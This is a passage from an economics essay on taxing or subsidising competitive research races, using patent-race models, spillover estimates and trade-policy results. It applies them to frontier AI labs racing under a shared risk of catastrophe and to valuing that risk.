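| Discount rate | 257% | 94% | 134% | 98% |
| Number of firms | 0% | 0% | 266% | 93% |

The rate is very sensitive to these mistakes. If the regulator underestimates the prize by half, the rate drops from 171% to 36%. But most of the errors lose less than a sixth of the possible benefit, for the same reason that a 100% tax did nearly as well as the ideal one. The loss is smaller still if the regulator makes the same mistake about the prize and the social value, perhaps because both estimates come from one sales forecast. The two errors then partly cancel, giving a rate of 111% or 218%, and the tax removes at least 94% of the waste in either case.

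The worst mistake is to miss a competitor. A regulator who believes there is only one firm sees no business stealing and sets no tax. This could happen if a firm works in secret, or in a market with free entry, where the number of firms can change after the regulator sets the rate.

The regulator also has to know how steeply costs rise with speed, which is harder to learn than what research costs today. Suppose a success rate of *h* costs *h*³/3 a year instead of *h*²/2. Firms then respond less to a given tax, because the savings from slowing down shrink faster as they slow. The right tax rate becomes 312%, but a regulator who assumed *h*²/2 and set the rate at 171% would still recover 94% of the waste.

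*Subsidizing Research Programs With Severe Information Constraints* (2017) examined the opposite problem, in which a government wants more research but knows very little about the firms. The subsidies that do best in the worst case are pure matching subsidies, where the government adds a fixed proportion to whatever a firm spends. A flat effort tax instead takes a fixed proportion of that spending. The result doesn't automatically carry over to taxes, but it suggests that a single flat rate may be sensible when information is poor. The paper also found that the government cannot reach the ideal outcome if raising public money is itself costly. An effort tax has an advantage here because it brings in money.

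In the two-firm example, a tax would do more harm than no tax only if it exceeded about 830%, nearly five times the right rate. That margin depends on assuming that the discovery is worth the same to society as to the winner. If it is worth many times more to society, firms may already be doing too little research, in which case even a small tax would make matters worse.

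## When should research be subsidised instead?

A discovery is usually worth more to society than to the winner, for the reasons Arrow gave. As the social value *S* rises above the prize *V*, the right tax falls from 171% to zero and then becomes a subsidy.

### Where the tax reaches zero

Without a tax, each of the two firms keeps to a success rate of 0.696 a year however large *S* is. If both work at rate *h*, the race is worth

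*N* = (2*hS* − *h*²) / (*r* + 2*h*)

to society. As before, the planner adds speed until *S* − *N* = *h*. Putting the formula for *N* into this rule and solving for *S* gives

*S* = *h* + *h*²/*r*.

This is the social value at which a planner would choose a given *h*. With *h* at 0.696 and *r* at 0.1, it is 0.70 + 4.84, or about 5.5. The firms therefore already work at the planner's speed if the discovery is worth 5.5 times as much to society as to the winner. The tax formula for two firms still holds above and below that value, using the planner's new *h*.

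| Social value divided by prize | Planner's success rate for each firm | Right policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | tax of 171% |
| 2 | 0.40 | tax of 79% |
| 3 | 0.50 | tax of 41% |
| 5 | 0.66 | tax of 6% |
| 5.5 | 0.70 | neither |
| 10 | 0.95 | subsidy of 28% |
| 20 | 1.37 | subsidy of 50% |

A government that sets the 171% tax because it wrongly assumes *S* equals *V* can do harm well before *S*/*V* reaches 5.5. Untaxed firms spend 0.211*V* more than they would under the tax, but the earlier discovery is worth an extra 0.089*S*. The tax therefore does harm once *S* is more than 2.4 times *V*. If the ratio were 10, the tax would cost society 68 million dollars, compared with the 12.2 million it saves when the ratio is 1.

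The figure of 5.5 is high because the untaxed race lasts less than nine months on average. The discovery already has a present value of 93% of *S*, so making it instantly would add only another 7% of *S*. The figure would be lower in a slower race, where there is more to gain from speed.

| Version of the race | Average wait without a tax | Break-even ratio of *S* to *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, discount rate 10% | 0.7 years | 5.5 |
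| Two firms, discount rate 5% | 0.7 years | 10.0 |
| Two firms, discount rate 20% | 0.7 years | 3.3 |
| Five firms, discount rate 10% | 0.2 years | 20.8 |
| Two firms, research ten times as costly | 6.1 years | 1.5 |

The most important case is the last row, where research costs ten times as much at every speed and two firms take six years on average. If the discovery is worth twice the prize, the best policy in this case is a 20% subsidy, compared with a 79% tax in the original race.

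### How much of the value does the winner capture?

Pankaj Tandon studied the same problem from the firm's side in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (1983). His model leaves out time and treats research as random sampling, like drilling test wells. Anyone may pay to take a sample, and the winner captures a share *g* of the discovery's social value. If *g* is above some threshold, free entry leads to too much research.

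Suppose each research project costs 1 million dollars and produces a design worth anything from zero to 100 million, with every value equally likely. Society uses only the best design. With *n* projects, the best one is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) million on average, so nine projects yield 90 million and ten yield 90.9 million. A planner would stop at nine, since the tenth adds 0.9 million and costs 1 million.

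A firm considering a tenth project has a one in ten chance of owning the best design. It expects to receive *g* times 9.1 million, most of which would otherwise have gone to one of the first nine. It enters if *g* is at least 11%.

| Share *g* that the winner captures | Projects under free entry | Expected value of the best design (millions) | Net value to society (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 80 | 76 |
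| 10% | 9 | 90 | 81 |
| 25% | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 50% | 49 | 98 | 49 |
| 100% | 99 | 99 | 0 |

With free entry and cheap projects, letting inventors capture half the value of their inventions leads to more than five times too many projects, even though they seem underpaid and Arrow's argument would suggest a subsidy. Letting them capture only 5% does much less damage, because the first few projects supply most of the value.

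Firms enter until *g* times the average value per project equals the cost, while a planner stops when the value added by one more project equals the cost. The threshold for *g* is therefore that added value divided by the average. At nine projects, the average is 10 million and one more adds about 1 million, so the threshold is about a tenth.

The threshold is much higher when the value of extra projects falls more slowly. If quadrupling the number of projects doubled the value of the best design, one more project would always add half the average value per project, and the threshold would be 50%. The threshold is also higher when projects are expensive. If each cost 25 million, a planner would want only one, and a second would enter only if *g* were at least 75%.

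The race gives the same pattern, since *g* is *V* divided by *S*. A break-even ratio of 5.5 means firms overspend if they capture more than 18% of the social value. With research ten times as costly, they overspend only if they capture more than 67%.

### When rivals learn from each other

A low *g* can mean that customers get most of the value, or that rivals do. The second case is more complicated because rivals can use what they learn to compete with the firm that paid for the research.

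*Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries* (Leahy and Neary, 1997) models firms that first do research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. The spillover rate is the fraction of a firm's cost saving that each rival gets for free. At a rate of 20%, research that cuts a firm's unit cost by a dollar cuts each rival's by 20 cents.

Without spillovers, a firm has a reason to do more research than would minimise its total costs, because lower production costs let it sell more, and rivals who foresee this produce less. Michael Spence showed in 1984 that spillovers weaken this motive, since the firm's research also strengthens its rivals. In 1988, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modelled two firms that can choose their research jointly. When the spillover rate is above 50%, joint decisions lead to more research, more output and higher welfare than separate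 ones, because each firm takes into account what the other learns from its research.

Leahy and Neary worked out that if firms compete on quantity and make their research decisions separately, the government should tax research when spillovers are very low and subsidise it once spillovers pass a small threshold. With identical products and a straight-line demand curve, the threshold is 20% for two firms and 8% for ten. If firms compete on price, the government should always subsidise research.

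Those thresholds assume that the government also subsidises output to correct the high prices that come with few sellers. If it cannot, research policy has to address those prices too, and a research subsidy helps by lowering costs and so prices. The thresholds then fall to zero for two firms and 6% for ten. Leahy and Neary were less enthusiastic about joint research than earlier economists were. Firms always gain from it, so they need no encouragement, and in many cases it leaves society little better off than a full cartel would.

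In a pure race, spillovers must be much stronger than in Leahy and Neary's model to justify a subsidy. Doraszelski's result put the dividing line at a loser's reward of about 64% of the winner's. Part of the difference arises because Leahy and Neary count customers' gains and Doraszelski does not. The rest comes from the prize structure, since all of Leahy and Neary's firms stay in business after the research ends.

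### Why a government may subsidise its own firms

Governments also subsidise research to help their own firms against foreign ones. Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, explained why this can benefit the subsidising country even if the research has no spillovers. Their model has two firms in different countries, both selling only to buyers outside those countries. Each government cares about its own firm's profit minus the cost of any subsidy.

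A subsidy to the home firm can be worthwhile because it leads the foreign firm to do less research. Without that effect, it would merely move money from taxpayers to shareholders, since the home firm has already chosen the research budget that suits it best. The foreign firm would cut back if it expected the home firm to do a great deal of research, but it has no reason to believe an announcement to that effect when carrying it out would be unprofitable. A subsidy makes the extra research profitable, so the foreign firm expects it and cuts back.

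Suppose each firm earns 100 million without subsidies. In one version of the model with straight-line demand, these are the best subsidy for a single country and the outcome when both countries subsidise:

| Policy | Country A's net gain (millions) | Country B's net gain (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 100 | 100 |
| Only A subsidises | 109 | 60 |
| Both subsidise | 73 | 73 |

Both countries would be better off if neither subsidised, although foreign buyers would lose some of their price cuts. But neither wants to stop alone, because if A dropped its subsidy while B kept the one in the last row, A's gain would fall from 73 to 67 million. Spencer and Brander found that if governments could also subsidise exports, both would do so and tax research. They considered this case less relevant because trade rules restrict direct export subsidies.

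The argument for a subsidy depends on the foreign firm doing less research when the home firm does more. Spencer and Brander noted that if the foreign firm does more, the home government should tax its own firm. The foreign firm does do more in the running race, where firms pay by the year and each speeds up when its rival does. A government that moves first would therefore tax its own firm at about 14% to slow the foreign one. The tax would raise the value of the home firm's place in the race, including the tax revenue, by only half a percent. In Loury's version, where firms pay at the start, the foreign firm slows down when the home firm speeds up, and the best policy is a subsidy of about 3%. In both versions, the government has a far weaker motive to intervene than in a contest for export sales.

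A country with several racers also has the corrective reason to tax that Bagwell and Staiger described, and this reason is stronger when more of the racers are at home. With three firms and a social value again equal to the prize, a government that counts all three firms wants a tax of 266%. If only two of the firms are at home, and the home government takes the foreign firm's speed as given, it wants a tax of 40%. If only one is at home, it wants no tax beyond the small strategic one. A country that hosts most of the racers may therefore choose to slow them in its own interest, but by less than would be best for the world.

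### Which force is larger in practice?

For decades, economists who estimated the returns to research had trouble telling spillovers from business stealing, because the data show only the net effect of one firm's research on another's profits. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two by measuring how close firms are in technology and in product markets. A camera maker and a telescope maker may patent similar lenses but sell to different customers, so each can learn from the other without losing sales. Two firms that sell similar products based on unrelated technology can take sales from each other but have little to learn from each other.

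Bloom and colleagues measured how close firms were in technology by comparing the mix of patent classes in which they held patents, and how close they were in the market by comparing the mix of industries in which they made their sales. For each firm, they then calculated two totals of other firms' research, one weighted by closeness in technology and the other by closeness in the market. If a firm becomes more productive when the first total grows, that suggests a spillover. If its market value falls when the second grows, that suggests business stealing. They found both effects in data on US firms, but spillovers were larger, and the return to society from research was at least twice the private return.

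Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. A firm's market value relative to its assets rose by about 3% when research by its technological neighbours rose by 10%, and fell by a little under 1% when research by its market rivals rose by 10%.

They converted these estimates into yearly returns on an extra dollar of research by multiplying them by 2.345, the median firm's sales in dollars for each dollar of its accumulated research. This gives the following breakdown.

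| Source of return | Return to the firm | Return to society |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own higher productivity | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Sales taken from rivals | 10.1% | none |
| Higher productivity of technological neighbours | none | 54.2% |
| Total | 13.6% | 57.7% |

Business stealing makes up about three quarters of the private return, compared with 44% in the two-firm race. The social return is still four times the private return because the benefit to neighbours is so large. Heavy business stealing therefore does not prove that firms do too much research. The first study, using the original method, estimated a social return of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%.

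The factor of four implies that research should be subsidised, even though it is below the break-even ratio of 5.5, because the two ratios compare different things. The break-even ratio compares the value of the whole discovery to society with its value to the winner. The factor of four compares what one more dollar of research brings society with what it brings the firm, and if society gains more, the firm is doing too little research. In the running example, the return to society on a little more speed would be four times the firm's only if the discovery were worth about 37 times the prize, and the right policy would then be a subsidy of 64%.

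The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Lucking and colleagues assumed that half of the market value lost to rivals comes from lost output and half from lower prices, and that all firms are alike in size and connections. The social return also depends almost entirely on one estimate, the effect of neighbours' research on productivity. That effect could be spurious if good times in a technology raised both research and sales. To check, they used only the changes in research caused by tax credits, and the estimate rose slightly. In the same test, the effect of neighbours' research on market value fell by two thirds, but that effect isn't used to calculate the social return.

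These studies do not directly measure the waste from several laboratories chasing one discovery. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) includes it in a model of the whole economy, where a parameter, λ, describes how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling research doubles the number of new ideas if λ is 1, but yields 41% more if λ is 0.5 and 19% more if λ is 0.25.

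In Jones and Williams's typical case, with a real interest rate of 7%, firms spend 6.6% of national output on research. The best share is 17.0% when λ is 1, 11.1% when it is 0.5 and 6.5% when it is 0.25. A lower λ means more duplicated research, so the economy does slightly too much research only when duplication is heavy. Jones and Williams judged 0.5 to be a plausible lower bound for λ, based on studies of research and productivity.

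Jones and Williams also removed the distortions one at a time. If inventors could collect the full benefit to their customers, research would rise by 140%. If inventors took into account the crowding of other researchers, it would fall by half when λ is 0.5. If inventors stopped counting profits taken from older products as a gain, it would fall by 24%. The benefit to customers that inventors don't collect outweighs the waste from patent races, except when crowding is extreme and interest rates are very high. Their earlier paper, *Measuring The Social Return To R&D* (1998), estimated that the best level of research is at least two to four times the actual level.

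Denicolò and Zanchettin (2014), in *What Causes Over-investment in R&D in Endogenous Growth Models?*, went further, arguing that taking profits from an older product cannot by itself cause too much research, at least in the standard growth models. Suppose one firm makes a part for 10 dollars and sells it for 12, because the next-best producer has costs of 12. A newcomer that can make it for 8 dollars will charge just under 10. The old firm's profit of 2 dollars a part then goes to customers through the lower price. The newcomer's profit comes entirely from its lower costs, so it receives only value it created.

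That argument applies to firms that already have a product on the market, not to rivals that are still searching. When those rivals lose their chance of winning, no customer gains from their loss. Denicolò and Zanchettin accept that this crowding can lead to too much research. Harm to a rival that is still searching is the only kind in the two-firm race, so their criticism does not apply to the tax in that model.

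Recent estimates still point to large social returns. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate the return on US public research outside defence at 140% to 210%, as ITIF, a technology policy institute, reported in *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025). Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) puts the social value of each pound spent on research at 5 to 20 pounds. The public research figures are better evidence about spillovers than about races, because public laboratories don't compete for a patent prize.

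Some of the benefit also goes abroad. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the worldwide return on such research is roughly twice the domestic return. A government that counts only domestic benefits would therefore subsidise too little, even leaving aside any contest with foreign firms.

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) compares the costs and benefits of innovation for the economy as a whole, instead of tracing effects from firm to firm. Sales that one firm takes from another cancel out in the national total, so business stealing cannot inflate the result. The estimated social returns are still very large, even under conservative assumptions.

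### Why averages do not settle a single race

An economy can do too little research overall and still have too many firms chasing one discovery. Even if research on soil bacteria is worth subsidising, an eleventh company working on the same weight-loss drug may not be. The averages above combine both kinds of project.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) showed how competition can produce this pattern. In their model, too many researchers choose the problems with the highest returns, solving them too soon and leaving worse ones for later. In the extreme case, the whole research effort is worth no more than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem solved. A general subsidy could then increase total research while leaving the most crowded races as wasteful as before. Duplication is also likely to be worst in the most attractive races, so the average return may be a particularly poor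 guide to them.

### Two readings for AI

The case for subsidising AI research is that users can gain more from AI than they pay for it. Suppose a company pays a developer 1 million dollars a year for an AI system that saves it 10 million. The developer's prize includes the 1 million, but the other 9 million goes to the company and perhaps to its customers. If other firms learn from how the system works, the gap between *S* and *V* grows. When a better model replaces an older one, users may also gain what the older model's developer loses, as in Denicolò and Zanchettin's argument. However, any expected losses from a catastrophe would lower *S*, and existing research credits already cover part of the cost of research.

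The case for a tax is that competing developers duplicate each other's work. If five developers each train a model that does nearly the same work, users gain much less than five times the benefit of one model, while the research may cost nearly five times as much. A developer that releases its model two months before the others can take a large share of the customers, but society gets only two months' extra use, and the rest of the developer's gain comes at its rivals' expense.

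Fast imitation can be a reason to subsidise research or to tax it. If a rival can copy a new method cheaply, leading is worth little more than following, and developers may do too little of the research that others can copy. If instead each rival has to pay for its own chips, staff and training runs to reach the same result, imitation is expensive duplication. Similar performance across several models doesn't show which has happened. One would have to know what the followers spent and how much they learned from the leader.

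Whether to tax or subsidise research also depends on what counts as the discovery. With five developers and the costs of the running example, the race lasts under three months, and a tax is right unless the discovery is worth more than 21 times the prize. If research costs ten times as much, the race lasts just over two years, and the threshold falls to 3 times the prize. The shorter race resembles a race to release the next model slightly sooner, while the longer one resembles a search for a method nobody has yet. A government might reasonably tax the first kind of research and subsidise the second, if it could tell which kind a developer was funding.

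## What does a shared risk of catastrophe add to the tax?

In the running example, no tax or subsidy is needed when the discovery is worth about 5.5 times as much to society as to the winner. This assumes the discovery can only do good. Suppose instead that with probability *p* it causes a catastrophe, which destroys the winner's prize and costs society a further amount *L*.

### When the discovery itself is the danger

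Let the prize *V* be 1, or 100 million dollars, as before. The social value *S* is 5.54 and *L* is 50, or 5 billion dollars. The winner now expects only (1 − *p*)*V*, and the discovery's expected value to society is

(1 − *p*)*S* − *pL*.

The planner's rule is the same as before, with this value in place of *S*. The tax formula for two firms becomes

1 + *t* = (1 − *p*)(*r* + *h*) / (*h*(*r* + 1.5*h*)),

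where *h* is again the planner's choice. If *p* is 5%, the expected value to society falls from 5.54 to 2.76, and the planner's success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.48 for each firm. Without a tax, the firms slow down only to 0.66, since the danger costs them just 5% of their expected prize. A tax of 41% brings them down to 0.48.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected value to society | Planner's success rate for each firm | Effort tax needed |
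|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.54 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 1% | 4.98 | 0.66 | 5% |
| 2% | 4.43 | 0.62 | 11% |
| 5% | 2.76 | 0.48 | 41% |
| 8% | 1.09 | 0.28 | 136% |
| 9% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 266% |
| 10% or more | below 0 | 0 | high enough to stop research |

When the chance of catastrophe reaches about 10%, the expected loss exceeds the expected benefit and the planner no longer wants the discovery. This limit is lower for discoveries with smaller benefits. If *S* were equal to *V*, a 1% chance would raise the tax from 171% to 324%, and at 2% the planner would no longer want the discovery.

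Much more money is at stake above the limit than below it. At 5%, the right tax adds only 2.4 million dollars to a race worth about 228 million to society. At 15%, the untaxed race has an expected cost to society of 285 million, and stopping the research would avoid all of it. A tax of 41% would reduce that cost only to 269 million, because it would delay the discovery by about four months without making it any less dangerous.

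A regulator's mistakes can therefore cost far more than when overspending was the only problem. A regulator who estimates the risk at 5% when it is really 15% loses almost all of the possible benefit. One who makes the opposite mistake and stops the research gives up 228 million.

### Does fear of the catastrophe slow the firms?

The firms in this example lose only the prize in a catastrophe. Real developers would also suffer along with everyone else, which gives them more reason to be careful. Suppose each firm would lose an additional 10, ten times the prize, in a catastrophe, whichever firm caused it. With *p* at 5%, a firm working alone would then cut its success rate from 0.35 to 0.22, while two racing firms would cut theirs only from 0.66 to 0.62.

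A firm in a race gains little safety by holding back, because its rival will probably make the same discovery soon and expose it to the same danger. The loss that both would suffer in a catastrophe therefore affects the firm's decision only to the extent that holding back delays the discovery. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that in a pre-emption game this shared loss has no effect on the firm's decision, and proposes a liability that falls only on the developer who deploys.

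### Why the charge need not exceed the prize

As *L* rises, the tax as a percentage of research spending grows without limit in this example. But if the government instead charges firms directly for their success rate, the charge per unit never has to exceed the expected prize, (1 − *p*)*V*, however large *L* is. Suppose the charge is *c* a year for each unit. A firm with success rate *h* then has expected winnings of *h*(1 − *p*)*V* a year and pays *ch*, which is the same as racing for a prize of (1 − *p*)*V* − *c*. Once *c* reaches (1 − *p*)*V*, that prize is zero and the firm stops its research.

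The charge therefore never needs to exceed the prize, whether *L* is 50 or 50 million. These are the charges needed when *L* is 50:

| Probability of catastrophe | Charge per unit of success rate, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.27 |
| 9% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.80 |

The charge is lower at 20% than at 10% because the firms expect to collect less of the prize, so a smaller charge is enough to deter them.

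The percentage tax grows without limit only because the example assumes that very slow research costs almost nothing, so even a very high percentage adds little to the cost. If every unit of success rate cost at least 0.1 a year, a tax of 800% would stop the research when *p* is 10%. So a regulator who is sure that the discovery would do more harm than good can set a tax high enough to stop the research without knowing how much more harm it would do. The size of *L* matters when the discovery is still worth having and the regulator has to choose how fast it should come.

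In that case, charging the winner for the whole expected harm can be a mistake, because the winner collects only 18% of the benefit. With *p* at 5%, the expected harm is 2.5, more than twice the prize, so a charge of that size would end a search worth 228 million to society.

The limit on the charge also assumes that firms race only for the prize, but a developer may also race to stop a rival it believes would be more careless. If it puts its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 15%, and a catastrophe would be as bad for it as losing ten times the prize, then keeping the rival from winning is worth as much to it as the prize. The charge might then have to be about twice the prize. Governments that want a technology for military reasons may also pay more than any commercial prize would justify.

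### When speed makes the catastrophe more likely

With a fixed *p*, slowing down only postpones the danger. Many proposals to slow AI are instead based on the claim that more time would let researchers make the technology safer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models an AI race in which the catastrophe hazard depends on speed.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Each also puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The hazard of catastrophe rises as AI becomes more capable and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been.

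Slowing down gives knowledge from safety research more time to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of that knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and labs would go at full speed even if they acted together.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize in a logit contest, where arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee the prize, as it would in a winner-takes-all patent race. A one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead by 2.5.

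If a lab finishes a month earlier, it gets its gains sooner, which is worth 0.25% of its stake, meaning everything it expects to gain if no catastrophe happens. Its chance of winning also rises from 33.3% to 35.0%. Gan assumes that the prize is half of what the three labs together stand to gain, which makes it 1.5 times one lab's stake. The better odds are worth another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75% of the lab's stake.

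Against this, each lab weighs only the hazard from its own research, which is a third of the industry's. It slows down until a third of the hazard saved by another month of delay equals 2.75%. Multiplying by the number of labs gives Gan's condition for the speed of the race:

*V* = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*q*.

Here *V* is how much one more month of delay would reduce the hazard across the industry, not the private prize. *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the discount rate per month, *k* (Gan's κ) measures how much a lead improves a lab's odds, and *q* (Gan's π) is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the right-hand side is 8.3% a month.

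If the labs instead chose one speed for all, nobody could get ahead and they would count the whole hazard. They would slow down until

*V* = *r*,

or 0.25% a month. A racing lab therefore refuses any further delay unless a month of it saves 33 times as much hazard as the labs would require if they acted together. The table shows both outcomes, and two in which Gan removed one of the causes of racing. The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

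| | Share of computing power in capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts the full hazard of its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common speed achieves. If each lab instead starts by counting the full hazard of its own research, the probability drops to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two orders is 65%. The two effects reinforce each other because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including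 a better chance at the prize.

### The tax that Gan's conditions imply

Gan does not calculate a tax, but the two conditions above are enough to derive one. At the common speed, another month saved adds 0.25% to the industry's hazard, and a lab counts a third of that, or 0.08%. Its private gain from the month is 2.75%. To make it stop there, a tax has to take the difference, about 2.7% of its stake for every month by which it arrives earlier. For *N* labs, the formula is

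tax = (*r* + *kq*) × (*N* − 1)/*N*.

Of the 2.7% tax, 2.5 percentage points come from business stealing and only 0.17 points from the hazard that a lab imposes on the other two. The hazard part is small because a corrective tax is based on the harm done at the speed the planner wants, not at racing speed. Each month saved at racing speed adds 8.3% to the industry's hazard, but little of this danger remains at the planner's slower speed.

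A 2.5% tax that corrected only for business stealing would lead to a takeoff of 55 months and a 12% chance of catastrophe (the third row of the table). If the tax corrected only for the shared hazard, it would be 0.17%, and the labs would finish in about 19 months. In this scenario, then, the business-stealing tax from patent race theory would account for most of the reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

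The risk of catastrophe is still the reason for having the tax. The labs in Gan's model do not pay for research out of their final gains, so there is no wasted spending for a tax to correct. Without the risk, going as fast as possible would be best for each lab and for the labs as a group, and no tax would be needed. The risk makes a slower pace desirable, and business stealing determines most of the tax needed to reach that pace.

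The tax has to be a percentage of what the lab's stake is worth at the time, including any improvement in its odds. A lab that finished in 18 months while paying this tax would give up about three quarters of its stake. A fixed sum per month would not quite be enough, because a lead becomes more valuable as it grows. Under a fixed sum, a lab that arrived 14 months early while the others kept to the common speed would pay 37% of its original stake and gain about 40%.

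This tax barely changes with the number of labs, unlike the one in the running example. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, it is 2.4% for two labs, 2.7% for three and 2.5% for five. An extra rival adds to the harm a lab's lead does to others, but it also lowers each lab's chance of winning, so a lead improves the lab's own prospects by less in absolute terms.

The charge is hard to convert into a tax on research effort because the effect of extra research depends on how much labs already do. At full speed, moving another percentage point of computing power into research brings the end of the takeoff period forward by about three days. At the common speed, where labs do almost no capability research, a hundredth of a percentage point brings it forward by more than a month. A flat charge on research computing would therefore have to be nearly four times a lab's stake for each percentage point,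 which in practice is close to a ban on capability research.

### How much of this depends on the scenario?

Gan's numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate the actual risk. The 75% probability of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The strength of the contest, and therefore most of the tax, depends on that assumption.

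Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common speed reduces the probability to 3.8%. Removing the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if it is done first and 20% if it is done second, with an average of 44%. The implied tax falls to about 0.5% of a lab's stake per month, and business stealing makes up two thirds of it. When research is less dangerous, a weaker contest is enough to explain why labs race at the assumed speed, so there is less business stealing to correct.

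If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest in the model can reproduce the assumed speed, because discounting and the shared hazard alone would make labs go faster. The model also can't reproduce that speed if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the full-speed probability.

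Gan's benchmark also counts only the labs' gains and losses, leaving out the benefits of AI to customers and the harm of a catastrophe to everyone else. Adding that harm hardly changes the tax. A tax of 2.75% per month cancels the labs' private gain from speed, so they choose whatever speed makes a catastrophe least likely. Even a planner who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe would have no reason to set a higher tax. The same limit applies in the running example, where the charge never had to exceed the prize.

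Customers' benefits matter more. If a catastrophe harmed only the labs, the untaxed race would already have the right speed if each month of earlier arrival gave customers benefits worth 8% of the labs' combined stakes. If a catastrophe would also do everyone else harm worth ten times those stakes, the monthly benefit to customers would have to be about 90% of the stakes for the untaxed race to have the right speed.

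A tax would also have to cover every lab in the race. When one of Gan's labs slows to the common speed alone, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. A tax in a country with one of the three labs would have the same problem.

Gan found that complete and immediate publication of research could have the same effect as a common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would advance the others' work as much as its own. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publication also helps foreign rivals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

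### Putting a value on the loss

The regulator in the running example has to know whether *p* is above or below the limit at which the discovery stops being worth having. That limit depends on how large *L* is compared with *S*. The regulator could estimate *L* from the values that governments already place on safety.

US agencies commonly value an American life at about 10 million dollars. Jones (2025) pointed out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 100,000 dollars a person, more than a year's output per person. By the same math, a discovery worth 20,000 dollars to each person would justify only about a 0.2% risk of death.

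This comparison becomes unreliable if AI makes people much richer, because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person. Jones (2023) allowed for this in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In one version, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

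| γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or more, consumption can improve a person's life only up to a limit, so even unlimited consumption is worth only a small risk of losing everything. The value of a longer life has no such limit, so a person might reasonably accept a greater risk of dying in a catastrophe in return for a lower risk of dying from disease.

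These limits imply very different taxes. Each limit implies a ratio of *L* to *S*, just as the 10% limit in the running example implies that *L* is about nine times *S*. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5% and the rest of the example is unchanged. With γ near 1 and growth of 10%, the right tax is 3.5%. With γ at 2, the research should stop. If γ is 2 but AI also halves the death rate, the right tax is 5.5%. Economists who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether to tax research lightly or prohibit it.

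Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones found that a lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because many future people would live longer. The calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than that would accept less risk.

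The later paper takes the development of AI as given and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. In its baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a year's entire output would remove half of that reducible part. Americans should then spend 15.8% of output a year on reducing the risk, even if they care only about people alive today. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones ended by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but did not answer.

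### When the developer disagrees about the danger

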